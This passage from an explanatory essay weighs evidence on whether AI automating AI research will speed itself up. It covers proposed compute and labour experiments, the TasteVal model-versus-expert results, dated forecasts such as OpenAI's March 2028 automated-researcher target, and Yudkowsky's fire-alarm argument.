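- **Compute:** give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve AI methods, with the amount of labour held fixed.
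- **Scale:** test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers need fewer expensive experiments.
- **Data:** train models with old and new methods on old and new data, to separate better methods from better data.

The result of the compute experiment could reverse Ho and Whitfill's conclusions. They estimate that compute has about two thirds of the weight in AI research and labour has the other third. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, only labour's share counts towards the feedback loop. Their central estimates of r then fall from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, so the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

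They doubt that experiments will settle the question completely. Testing methods at the scale of the latest models takes as much compute as training one, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on their essay suggested instead studying what makes real research tasks hard to automate, such as how much data AI needs to learn them.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams inside AI companies random amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they propose replacing the human labour with AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking managers would be cheap, but they may be no better at estimating this than developers were at estimating their own uplift.

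Doubling one input may also be too small a change to reveal the elasticity. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that noise could easily hide. Ten times the labour raises effort 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second. An experiment could practically make a change that large with AI agents, though not by hiring people.

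A trial could also measure how much research productivity rises as models improve. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index adds about 15% to research productivity. The trial could randomly assign researchers to use models ten points apart. At the 15% threshold, researchers with the better model would be about four times as productive as the others.

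### What researchers have tested so far

The closest published experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems. Everyone had the same limit of 40 hours on a single AI chip. The same coding agent wrote and ran all the experiments, so the results depended mainly on choosing experiments well and drawing the right conclusions.

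Researchers measured how much compute each model needed to match the best expert's result. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration.

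Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more AI thinking can make up for limited compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of stopping to wait. This raised the total cost by 53% and made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with compute. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency.

In another test, the models couldn't see the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts' results came from the easier version with visible scores. If hiding the score halves the multiplier for every model, the loss equals only about three months of progress at the recent rate. That would be evidence for a small gap, but the models still didn't have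 to choose which problem to study.

According to an AI classifier, none of 540 AI submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence against AI. A clearer weakness was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, while the best experts measured chance variation at the start.

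When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that improving research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on problems needing one chip carries over to research at the largest AI companies.

Researchers have gathered much less evidence from inside those companies. Whitfill and Wu could study only past spending, and their results were inconclusive. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from experiments that randomise compute and labour. Like Chan and colleagues, they also want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

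Those figures could change estimates of r without any experiment. For example, if OpenAI spent 5% of its research budget on running coding models, then accounting for the recent growth in their use would lower Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r from 1 to about 0.7.

### Claims with deadlines

Several forecasts will soon be easier to judge. Cunningham and colleagues' review includes two of them, one by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and one from a 2025 METR survey about effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of software.

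| Source | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best humans at AI research | Early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace a company's whole research staff | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | 60% chance that AI can build its own successor unaided | End of 2028 |
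| METR's survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast: 20% chance (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | By 2029 |

In its September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI repeated its target of March 2028, then 18 months away. Even a clear miss in 2028 would show only that the gap is above 1, not that it is large, because the gap wouldn't reach 2 until September 2029 or 5 until March 2034. The result also depends on how much human direction the definition of a researcher allows.

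The mid-2028 claim is a tentative extrapolation from METR's time horizons, which Chan and colleagues say have doubled about every three months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons kept doubling every three months, they would reach about 7,700 hours by June 2028, or four years of work. Doubling every four months would give about 1,500 hours, or more than nine months of work. Doubling every seven months would give about 190 hours.

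These horizons are for 50% success. At 80% success, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about a tenth as long, and the same ratio would reduce 1,500 hours to about 150, less than a month of work. Checking the claim will also be expensive, because timing people on a three-month project takes about 480 hours per person. Unless someone chooses the projects and the required success rate in advance, both sides could claim to have been right.

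A probabilistic forecast has to be judged against another forecast. Suppose a sceptic gives Clark's event a 5% chance, compared with Clark's 60%. If it happens, the result favours Clark's forecast by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic's by only about 2.4 to 1 (95% against 40%). That second result would be even less informative if a company had paused work for safety reasons, because the pause wouldn't show that the work was harder than expected.

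### Whether missing signs are informative

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear warning before taking self-improving AI seriously. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. He expected no such alarm for general AI, because people could always argue about what each sign meant.

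Yudkowsky thought that the people building a technology may not see success coming. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky argued that experts' doubts would probably look much the same whether general AI was close or not, and he wasn't claiming that it was close.

Grace's response, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), questions how well the analogy works and argues that groups can overcome this reluctance without an alarm. The reaction to recent progress partly supports Yudkowsky. In the Cybernews poll, for example, researchers disagreed about whether AI that helps improve itself already exists.

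Missing signs are still informative even if there is no alarm. If seeing a sign would raise the probability of a small gap, not seeing it must lower that probability, as Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In the invented example, the probability of seeing no doubling was 0.5 with a small gap and 0.8 with a large one, so seeing none would have lowered the probability of a small gap from 50% to 38%.

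How much a missing sign matters depends on when people should have expected it. Suppose the probability of a doubling by 2023 was 5% if the gap is small and 2% if it is large. The absence of a doubling would then lower the probability of a small gap only from 50% to 49%. Acceleration may also be missing because the loop has only just become self-amplifying, as in Burtsev's model.

Forecasters can avoid arguing about this later by stating in advance how likely each sign is to appear by a given date if the gap is small, and how likely if it is large. For example, suppose both sides agree that if the gap is small, there is an 80% chance that blind reviewers at a major conference will accept AI-run research at close to the human rate by the end of 2028, and that if the gap is large, the chance is 20%. If that hasn't happened by then, someone who started at even odds should lower their probability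 of a small gap to 20%.
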